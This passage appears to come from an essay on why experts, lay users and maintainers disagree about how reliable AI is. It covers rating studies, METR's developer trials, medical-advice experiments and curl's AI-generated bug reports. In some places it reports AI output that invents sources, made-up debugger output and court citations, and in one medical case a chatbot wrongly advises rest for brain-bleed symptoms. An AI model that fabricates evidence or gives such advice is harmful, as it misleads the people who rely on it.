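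The benchmark's results also support METR's control. In 80% of the tasks in the new version, the model solution differs from the change the project had merged, and Cognition says its checks often found subtle edge cases in the merged code. In one case an agent found a security hole. Maintainers evidently accept some code that would fail a closer review, and they have no reason to review everyone's code equally closely.

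### Experts and laypeople on the same answers

Medical advice is harder for ordinary users to judge because they can't run it to see whether it works. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 non-experts rated answers from doctors and from a language model. They rated AI answers that physicians had labelled inaccurate about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the inaccurate advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated several models uniformly favourably and hardly distinguished between them. Five physicians rated the same answers, and laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians thought them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, this pattern might not appear in a larger study.

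Laypeople notice some bad advice. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged whether a chatbot's advice was accurate in a series of medical scenarios. When the advice was right, between 62% and 87% said so, depending on the scenario. When it was wrong about chest pain, 42% called it inaccurate, 27% called it accurate and the rest were neutral. In another scenario with wrong advice, 76.5% rejected it. A single detection rate for the public would hide how much the results vary between topics.

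Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, came closer to measuring detection directly. Raters judged whether an AI's reply to someone in distress endorsed that person's view of events, for example by agreeing that a friend had wronged them. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, but it can reinforce a one-sided account. Two clinically trained raters both marked it as present in 30 instances, and a majority of lay raters did so in 18 of those (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. When both experts thought endorsement was absent, the lay raters agreed 86% of the time.

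Suppose 30 of 100 replies contain endorsement. At these rates, lay raters would correctly flag 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 70. Their total of about 28 would be close to the correct number, but more than a third of the replies they flagged would contain no endorsement. Two groups can therefore agree on a failure rate while disagreeing about which outputs failed, and a survey that collected only the rate would not detect the disagreement.

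The lay raters also found replies from an AI acting as a friend about as helpful as those from one acting as a therapist, though the "friend" endorsed people's views more often. Some of the lay raters' misses may come from differing definitions of endorsement, since even the two experts agreed only moderately about it, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

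Evaluators with more expertise don't always find more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert checked the same 70 ChatGPT answers to questions about medicines. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of them, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. There was apparently only one person at each level, so these differences may reflect the individuals more than their training.

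The expert also found errors in more of the physicians' answers (17%) than the beginner (6%) or the advanced evaluator (7%) did. By the beginner's count, ChatGPT's answers were eight times as likely as the physicians' to contain an error, while by the expert's count they were about three times as likely. Although the three evaluators agreed poorly about how often either source was wrong, they all preferred the physician's answer in at least 97% of cases.

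In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared human examiners with an AI judge. Several models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and the examining committee scored the papers by GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a Polish model, 29 points apart. GPT-4o graded the same papers rather like the laypeople who found every medical answer good. Although it was given the correct analysis, it scored the best and worst papers only 5 points apart. It gave high marks for logical flow and the use of legal provisions, and missed many of the weaknesses that the committee listed.

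Other AI judges have done better. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and in the experiment on emotional support, two much newer models agreed substantially with the trained raters' average scores. Still, anyone who uses a model to grade another model's work should first compare its grades with experts' grades on the same kind of task.

### Experts against each other

We need to know how much experts disagree among themselves before we attribute a gap between experts and laypeople to their roles. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians assessed whether an AI's answer to a medical question met a particular criterion, such as seeking missing context. Physicians who graded the same case disagreed 22.5% of the time.

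The physicians passed 77% of cases overall. If two of them had passed cases at random at that rate, they would have disagreed about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They disagreed less often than that, but two physicians judging the same answer by the same written criterion still often came to different conclusions.

However, few of these physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from how a particular physician reacted to a particular answer, along with inconsistency. The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often physicians passed an answer. Two physicians who had each graded thousands of answers would therefore usually report fairly similar failure rates, even if they disagreed about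 many individual answers.

If disagreements between judges mostly cancel out over many cases, they can't explain why one group thinks AI is reliable and another thinks it is useless. They could explain it only if one group were consistently harsher, as METR's maintainers were compared with the tests.

Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13% of cases without these problems. They also disagreed on 13% of cases where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain. Many disputes about whether a chatbot gave a good answer may similarly arise because the user forgot to mention something. But missing information explains only a small part, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

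### What a label does to the judge

The physicians all knew the answers they were judging came from an AI, and METR's maintainers weren't told who had written the code. Outside experiments, people often know or guess the source, and this can change what they notice.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 Americans comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant rated the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5. One group read that a human had written the comments, and a second read that an AI had. A third group read that a human had written them with AI assistance, and a fourth that an AI had written them with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label.

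The labels made little difference to ratings of sound comments. But when participants thought a human had written a fallacious comment, they rated its logic 3.35 on average, compared with 2.53 when they thought an AI had written it and 2.40 when there was no label. The average was 3.37 for "human with AI assistance" and 2.59 for "AI with human assistance". So the human and "human with AI assistance" labels made participants more lenient towards bad arguments, while the AI label didn't make them harsher than they were without a label. Participants in the two more lenient groups also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests that they checked less carefully.

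If code reviewers behave the same way, they will miss more faults in a colleague's work than in an AI's, and the AI will look less reliable even if both made the same number of mistakes. A fair comparison therefore needs *blind review*, in which judges don't know who or what produced the work. Hiding names may not be enough to achieve this. METR pointed out that the maintainers in its study might have recognised AI-written code by its style, or remembered the human changes from when the projects merged them.

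The effect may be larger or smaller in other kinds of work, because a fallacy in a short comment is harder to identify than a program crash, which is obvious whatever the label. Nahar and colleagues also note that, in earlier experiments, people tended to rate writing and news lower when AI was involved but sometimes preferred AI advice when making decisions. Three language models judged the same comments, and each model's ratings changed little with the label, although some models were stricter overall than others.

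### Predicting the next answer from the last one

People who see the same answer and agree that it is correct can still differ in what they expect the model to get right next. Those expectations affect what they ask it to do, and so how often they see it fail. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced the *human generalization function* to describe how people go from an observed answer to an expectation about another question.

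An ordinary benchmark weights each question in the same way for every model. When people choose the questions, the weights depend on what they believe about the model, and its success rate becomes

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where the sum runs over all questions *x*. Here *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of their use of model *f* that people devote to question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer *f*(*x*) is right and 0 if it is wrong.

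A better model can have a lower success rate on the questions users choose to ask it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. On a test with 100 questions of each type, the first model gets 33% right and the second 67%. But a user who finds that the first model can do only arithmetic will ask it nothing else and see no failures. The same user might see the second model handle multivariable calculus, assume that it can also do single-variable calculus, ask it all 300 questions and see 100 failures.

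The second model still gives this user twice as many correct answers, so it is clearly the better tool if the user can spot and discard the wrong ones. If each wrong answer ends up in an engineering calculation, the user might well be safer with the first model.

To find out how people generalise from one answer to another, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in areas including law, mathematics and moral reasoning. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions they didn't change it, so the researchers concentrated on pairs for which a change seemed likely. A small language model trained on the responses predicted that people would change their estimate 46%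 of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Doubters who give up on AI after one silly mistake thus show an extreme form of a common tendency to react more to wrong answers than to right ones.

The researchers then used that small model's predictions to check whether people's expectations would match the performance of eight real systems. For users willing to rely on a system when they were at least 50% confident, the match was best for GPT-4, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who required 99% confidence, a threshold at which trusting a wrong answer counts far more heavily, GPT-4 came last. But the scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions for each system, so the order could easily be due to chance. The mathematical point that a better model can disappoint its users more is better supported than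 the claim that GPT-4 did so.

Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, and people have had two more years to learn what to expect. The experiment also measured an average person, so it doesn't show whether power users predict a model's failures better than novices do. Power users probably do for the tasks they know, since they have seen many more of the model's answers.

### How much disagreement is left

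We can compare these results using the ratio of two judges' odds of marking an output as a failure, the same measure used for the filter on a reviewer's cases. METR's maintainers had odds about 4.6 times those of the automated tests, or 2.7 times after adjusting for the human changes they rejected. The expert who checked ChatGPT's answers about medicines had odds 2.6 times those of the advanced evaluator. In HealthBench, a physician one standard deviation stricter than average would have about twice the odds of a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average.

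These figures come from different tasks and mostly from small groups, so they show the range only roughly. If the true failure rate is 5%, tripling the odds gives an estimate of about 14%. That is a serious difference for anyone deciding whether to check every output, but it is much smaller than the effect of the reviewer's imagined filter, which multiplied the odds by 12 and raised the estimate to 39%.

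If one person says that AI fails 2% of the time and another says it fails half the time, their estimates of the odds of failure differ by a factor of 49. None of these experiments produced a difference close to that large. Two people who disagree that much have probably seen different outputs, unless one of them barely checks the outputs or has a requirement the other has never considered.

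## Trials that compare what users believe with what they achieved

In the experiments above, people judged work that someone else had obtained from an AI. Most people form their opinion of AI while using it themselves, so they are judging both the tool and how well they used it. They also rarely have anything to compare the result with. A programmer who finishes a job with AI never learns how long the same job would have taken by hand. Researchers can supply that comparison by timing people with and without AI, or by scoring their answers. They can then ask the participants how well they think they did.

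### Sixteen developers against the clock

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After they had made these forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they didn't have to use AI when they thought it wouldn't help.

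Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, although they had detailed information about the projects and the developers' experience with AI. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

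At these rates, a task that takes 100 minutes by hand takes 119 minutes with AI. A developer who believes that AI saved 20% of the time will think the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand.

The developers were otherwise fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without (1 would be perfect). But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, probably because they find out how long every task took but do each task only once, so they can't check how much time AI saved.

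The developers saw the AI fail. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. So a person can have a realistic view of how often a tool fails and still misjudge how much time the failures take. Becker and colleagues think this optimism contributed to the slowdown, because developers who had noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have mistaken the lower effort for speed, or just preferred it.

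The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The gap between belief and result is better established, since even a 2% slowdown would be 22 percentage points from the 20% saving developers thought they had made.

The trial provides little evidence about power users. At first, the only developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor seemed to be faster with AI, which suggested that practice helps. Then a second developer corrected their own reported experience with Cursor to more than 100 hours. Including this person's tasks moved the estimate for experienced users from about 25% faster to roughly no difference. The developers also knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

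### The follow-up that lost its keenest users

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial has data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those 10, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the other 47, who came from a wider range of projects, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

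METR considers these numbers very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has grown, because the trial was losing the people and tasks AI probably helped most.

The losses began with recruitment, as a growing share of developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. More tasks were lost after the coin flip because some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

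Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits all ten, the trial will find a saving of about 27%. If they hold back the three on which AI helps most, it will find 4%. The coin flip still makes the comparison fair for the seven tasks submitted, but the trial has no data on the other three. Losing the keenest developers has the same effect, because all their tasks are missing. Unfinished tasks can also hide a saving. If developers give up on the slowest tasks they have to do by hand, working without AI will look quicker than it is.

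METR therefore regards its estimates as likely lower bounds on the true speed-up. This assumes that AI saves more time on the missing tasks, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt what developers say about that. But developers only have to be right, on the whole, about which tasks AI helps with most, not about how much time it saves. That seems plausible, at least for cases as extreme as 2 hours against 20.

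METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Lower pay gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI, so the refusals don't directly measure how much more they had come to value it. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals. The pay cut doesn't make the estimates any more reliable, because the people who would most miss AI are still likely to leave first. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, since some of the change from 19% slower to 18% faster could be due to which 10 of the original 16 developers came back at the lower rate.

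The timings also became less reliable, because developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The developers most likely to call AI indispensable are also the least willing to spend half their time without it, so selection by role leaves power users underrepresented in this randomised trial. A doubter who cites the 4% figure and a power user who replies that it doesn't describe people like them may both be right. METR plans to try other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay.

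Both trials predate the tools of late 2026. The first tested models from early 2025, and the second had produced its results by early 2026. By then, METR already thought developers were probably getting more out of AI than a year earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since.

### What people hear about a model before they use it

The developers in the first trial were optimistic at the start and remained so. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much people's prior opinions of a model persist once they use it. They assigned each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a page introducing their model. The page was accurate for a third of them, while another third read that they had a stronger model from the same family, and the rest that they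 had a weaker one. They then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write to an employer about a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

Before they started, people who expected a stronger model than the one they had gave its intelligence an average rating of 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. Using the models narrowed this gap but didn't close it, even though the people with inflated expectations had been using worse models on average.

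The descriptions also seemed to change how people worked. On the acronym task, people with inflated expectations sent more and shorter messages, mostly orders, and submitted text closer to the model's own wording. Those who expected little wrote longer messages and collaborated more. Some of this difference may be due to the models themselves, since anyone using GPT-3.5 has more reason to keep asking for another attempt.

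Each step up in the model's actual capability raised the quality of the finished work by 0.44 standard deviations, while each step up in its described capability raised it by 0.14, which could easily be chance. However, the experiment was small, and within its margin of error the description's effect could be almost 0.4.

The best predictors of whether people's opinion of a model rose or fell were whether it had met their expectations and whether they had come to feel more capable of doing the tasks with it. The quality of their work didn't predict the change. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings, including those behind public leaderboards, reflect expectations at least as much as performance. This conclusion may be too strong. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.3, as did the human raters' scores with each other. Such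 noisy measurements make a real link between quality and opinion look weaker than it is.

Still, the experiment gives one reason why the two camps in the public argument don't come to agree as they gain experience. Two people could get equally good work from a chatbot and come away with different opinions because one had read about its blunders and the other had heard a colleague recommend it. Frequent chatbot users were no less susceptible to the descriptions than infrequent users, although 162 participants are too few to settle that. The experiment also took place in a single session, so the difference in opinion might disappear over weeks of use.

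### The same models with and without the public

A model can perform very differently when people use it than it does in a test. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about everyday medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might be relevant and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

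When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

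The odds of failing to name a condition were at least 35 times as high for people using the models as for the models alone. The differences between judges in the previous section were all below a factor of 5. Someone who tests a model on complete case descriptions and someone who chats with it about a headache could therefore disagree in good faith almost as much as the two people who put AI's failure rate at 2% and 50%. When the task was choosing what to do, the factor was only about 1.6, because the models weren't very good at that on their own either.

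Some of the failures happened because the models lacked information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and only 7 of those people added more later. Across all the conversations, each model mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below its rate when working alone.

Users also left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. An answer needed only one correct condition to be scored as correct, which favoured longer lists and probably accounts for some of the gap between users and models.

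These failures can't fairly be blamed on user carelessness alone. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask them questions. A failure rate for medical advice to the public has to include failures that result from incomplete descriptions.

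Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated users could therefore be far too optimistic about how well real people will do with it.

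The data date from August to October 2024, so all three models are now very old. Newer models may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, but higher scores on complete cases wouldn't show that they do. Those scores haven't always risen much, either. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a test of how well successive ChatGPT models decide how urgently a patient needs care. Accuracy had improved only slightly since GPT-4, and the best model reached 74%. The test involved no human users, so it doesn't show whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed.

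### Misjudging the tool and misjudging oneself

People who overestimate how well they did with AI may be overrating the AI, or they may overrate their own results whatever tools they use. Researchers can tell which by also asking people who worked without AI how well they did.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared participants' estimated scores with their actual scores on 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. One group had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on every question, and another worked alone. The researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates of the final score.

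| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

Nearly everyone overestimated their score, and the average overestimate was almost the same with and without AI. ChatGPT raised the average score by 3.6 points, and the group using it estimated their scores 3.5 points higher than the other group did.

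These people were right to use ChatGPT, but they underestimated how much its answers needed checking. They believed about 14% of their answers were wrong, but 33% were. They also had little idea which answers were wrong. In an earlier experiment with the same questions, participants' confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong.

Participants in that earlier experiment did overrate ChatGPT itself, guessing that it would have got 17.7 questions right on its own when it averaged 13.65. This doesn't necessarily contradict the table. If the questions are harder than they look, people will overrate anyone who answers them, including themselves and a chatbot.

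Participants in the law test scored 12.98, only slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, while the people seeking medical advice did far worse than the models they used. One likely reason is that the law test had a button that copied each question into the chat, giving the model all the information, whereas someone with a worrying symptom has to decide what to type.

People estimate fairly well how long a short task takes by hand, but they underestimate how long it takes with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that take less than five minutes, some as simple as adding 27 and 56. People predicted that the tasks would take 99 seconds by hand, and another group took 94. The predicted time with AI was 43 seconds, but the actual time was 86. The expected saving was therefore 55.7 seconds, while the actual saving was 7.5 seconds and may have been due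 to chance. On the easier tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer, largely because people had to write or paste a prompt.

By contrast, people correctly predicted how much effort the tasks would take with AI but overestimated the effort of doing them by hand. An office worker who asks a chatbot to add two numbers may therefore misjudge both how fast the chatbot is and how hard the sum would have been without it.

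Using AI didn't correct these beliefs. When Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or by hand, those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked by hand, and were more inclined to think it was faster. In the hot stove effect, continued use corrects people who overrate something, but only if it reveals their mistake. Neither these participants nor METR's developers could see how long the same task would have taken the other way, so enthusiasts may overestimate the time AI saves for as long as people who quit underestimate it.

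People sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, every group underestimated their scores, by 0.93 of a question among those who had not used AI and 0.53 among those who had used it without any special feedback. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Whether people are over- or underconfident seems to depend more on the test than on AI use.

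In the law-test experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21. A rating one standard deviation above average was associated with overestimating by about 0.8 of a question more. Ratings of practical skill with AI and of the ability to appraise it critically had no clear relationship with overestimation. These results support a weaker claim than the one made by Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, who said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

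The participants rated their own literacy, and people who think highly of their knowledge may also think highly of their test scores. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI skills didn't predict how they used a chatbot or how well they did on a science task. So a power user's claim to know what AI can do is weak evidence by itself, but these correlations don't show that power users judge AI worse than novices do. To test that, researchers would have to measure how much people have used AI and compare their estimates with their results on their normal work.

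## Case reports from maintainers, courts and social media

Few people read randomised trials of AI tools. They are much more likely to hear that volunteer maintainers are overwhelmed by fake bug reports, or that a lawyer cited cases that don't exist. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but these stories seldom include the total number of uses, which readers would need to work out how often the tools fail.

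A failure you see yourself tells you more about reliability than one you see reported, because you know how many times you tried. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot invents a source once in a million answers, and you catch it doing so within your first ten. If the claim were true, the chance of that would be about 1 in 100,000, so you would have good reason to doubt it. A stranger's screenshot of the same mistake gives you much less reason, because among tens of millions of answers somebody was bound to get one.

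### Two years of bug reports to curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, and a small team read the security reports that strangers send in and decide which ones describe real vulnerabilities. Their experience is unusually useful because the observers stayed the same while the reports reaching them changed twice.

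In 2024, about 15% of the reports were valid. Then the team began to receive large numbers of "slop" reports, worthless AI output that the senders hadn't checked. Slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe a report that named a function that doesn't exist and a crash that doesn't happen, with made-up debugger output as proof. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* gives his estimate that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. On 1 February 2026, the project closed its bug bounty, which paid people for valid reports.

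By April the share had recovered to 15% or 16%, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, although reports had been arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and almost all of them involved AI. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) puts the volume at four to five times that of 2024. If we set the 2024 volume at 100 reports, these figures imply roughly the following:

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Not confirmed |
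| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | 225 | at most 11 | at least 214 |
| Spring 2026, as a yearly rate | 450 | 70 | 380 |

The team was confirming at least six times as many vulnerabilities as in 2025. It was also rejecting more claims than when AI slop was at its peak, though many of the rejected claims now described real bugs that didn't affect security. A maintainer could honestly say both that AI reports had become good and that they had never caused so much work.

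Even in 2025, the reports in the bounty inbox were a poor guide to what AI could find in curl. That September, a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent the team more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. According to a post in Stenberg's *Tag Archives*, the list led to about 50 fixes and contained remarkably few complete false alarms. That 25% isn't directly comparable with the inbox's 5%, because a fix is an easier standard to meet than a confirmed vulnerability. But in December, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then waiting for publication. A week later, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* that none of twelve new submissions on HackerOne, the platform that hosted the bounty, had held up. Good reports were arriving in the same period, some by email.

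### Why the reports improved

Between January and March 2026, AI models got better, the cash reward ended, and the project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub and back. Different people may also have started sending reports.

The platform probably mattered least. The reports on HackerOne had been bad before the move, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* wrote that slop had already turned up in the new GitHub inbox, though fewer reports were coming in. When the project returned to HackerOne in March, the reports there were good. In a post in his *Category Archives* from around the time of the return, he didn't yet know why the flood of slop had stopped and wondered whether the senders just hadn't found the new address.

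Ending the reward can't by itself explain a rise in good reports, though it could explain a fall in bad ones. The table shows 225 reports for 2025, of which at most 11 were valid. Without 154 of the bad ones, the valid share would have risen to 15.5%, but the team would have received only 71 reports instead of 450. People were also finding about 60 more real vulnerabilities than before.

They could have done that because the tools had improved, or because more skilled people had started using the existing ones. Suppose 30% of careful senders' reports are valid and 2% of careless senders' are. If careful senders' share of all reports grows from a tenth to half, the valid share rises from 4.8% to 16% without any change in the AI. Rogers' list shows that a careful person could already get good results in 2025. Stenberg can't check this explanation against his records, because most reporters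 are strangers, many use pseudonyms, and they rarely say which model they used.

Other projects provide better evidence. On 3 April, Willison quoted the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying that obviously wrong AI reports had given way to real ones about a month earlier. The kernel team takes security reports by email and had no bounty to cancel, so curl's policy changes can't explain the improvement there. The timing also fits, since Axios noted on 10 March that both Anthropic and OpenAI had launched automated products for securing code within the previous month.

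Better tools therefore seem the most likely main cause, and Stenberg agrees. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he points out that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that could explain the change. Nobody can say how much of curl's improvement would have happened if it had kept paying for reports. In May, Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* described GitHub's security staff as overwhelmed by reports about GitHub itself that showed no real security impact. GitHub still offered rewards, which suggests that money attracts junk. But outsiders can read curl's code and can't read most of GitHub's, which would also make their reports about GitHub weaker.

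### The same judges with a changing standard

The same people judged curl's reports throughout, but they didn't always apply the same standard. In October 2026, when curl was receiving about ten new reports a day, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that he planned to reject more reports of problems that couldn't hurt any real user. From 26 October, the project also had people submit minor vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, where anyone can comment.

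A few days later, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws, sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the team confirmed five of them (11%). Another 36 (80%) were "just bugs", compared with about 43% of ordinary reports earlier in the year. Three weren't even bugs, and one was completely wrong. In total, 91% of the scanner's reports identified something that needed fixing.

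The 11% looks like a decline from the spring's 15% or 16%, but Stenberg warns that the project now requires more before it calls something a vulnerability. If the old standard had counted just two more of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities, the share would have been 15.6%. These reports also came from a single source the project had invited, not from the public.

The distinction between a bug and a vulnerability was never clear. Stenberg (2026) described in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* how he confirmed a vulnerability in April and changed his mind the same day. One reporter disagreed with the curl team about a flaw involving web addresses that begin with a dot, and appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE sided with curl in June, more than four months after the appeal. Both parties agreed that the bug existed, and the team had fixed it long before,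 but they disagreed about whether it could plausibly harm anyone.

The latest weekly figures are too small to show a trend. In the week to 21 November the team received eight reports and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. If 15% of reports were still valid, more than a quarter of weeks with eight reports would have no valid ones. But according to the posts collected in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, even though it accepted no reports in July, when it took a month off to recover.

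### Whether agreement among maintainers adds evidence

In April, Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects had seen the same change, and people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had. He called the poll "unscientific". Those who answered were mostly his followers, and maintainers who had noticed nothing had less reason to reply. According to Elektroniktidningen, the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js also agreed with him under one of his posts.

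Each maintainer reads their own inbox, so if 28 of them say that the reports they receive improved in the spring, curl was very unlikely to be a fluke. But the inboxes aren't independent samples of what AI produces, because many of the same people run the same few models on all these projects. If those people all switched to a worse tool, the maintainers would probably all change their minds together. By a standard statistical formula, when *n* measurements all correlate with each other at *r*, their average is only as precise as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If the projects' experiences correlated at 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, 28 projects would give about as much information as two independent ones.

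Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the kernel's security list had become almost unmanageable because of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools." Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer who also maintains the network software HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. He argues that there is little point in keeping such flaws secret while developers prepare a fix, since someone else may publish them the next day.

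The share of reports that are valid can be almost meaningless unless we know how a project counts duplicates. Suppose an AI tool makes ten different claims about a program and five are right, an accuracy of 50%. Six people report each right claim and one person reports each wrong one, for 35 reports in total. A maintainer who counts every correct report as valid gets a valid share of 86%. A maintainer who counts only the first report of each flaw as valid, and the repeats as wasted time, gets 14%.

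Maintainers didn't all agree, either. In March, around the time the reports Kroah-Hartman received improved, others told Axios that AI-written reports without specific details were flooding their inboxes. Some may have seen the improvement a few weeks later. It may also have been smaller outside well-known projects such as curl and Linux, which probably attract better researchers than small projects do.

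### Invented citations in court

In 2023, lawyers representing a passenger in a New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a public database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed more than 500 cases by late 2025 and has grown since.

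A filing enters the database only if somebody notices that a citation is false, a judge writes about it instead of ignoring that part of the argument, and the decision reaches Charlotin. A false citation never appears there if the lawyer withdraws it after a phone call from the other side, or if the parties settle the next day.

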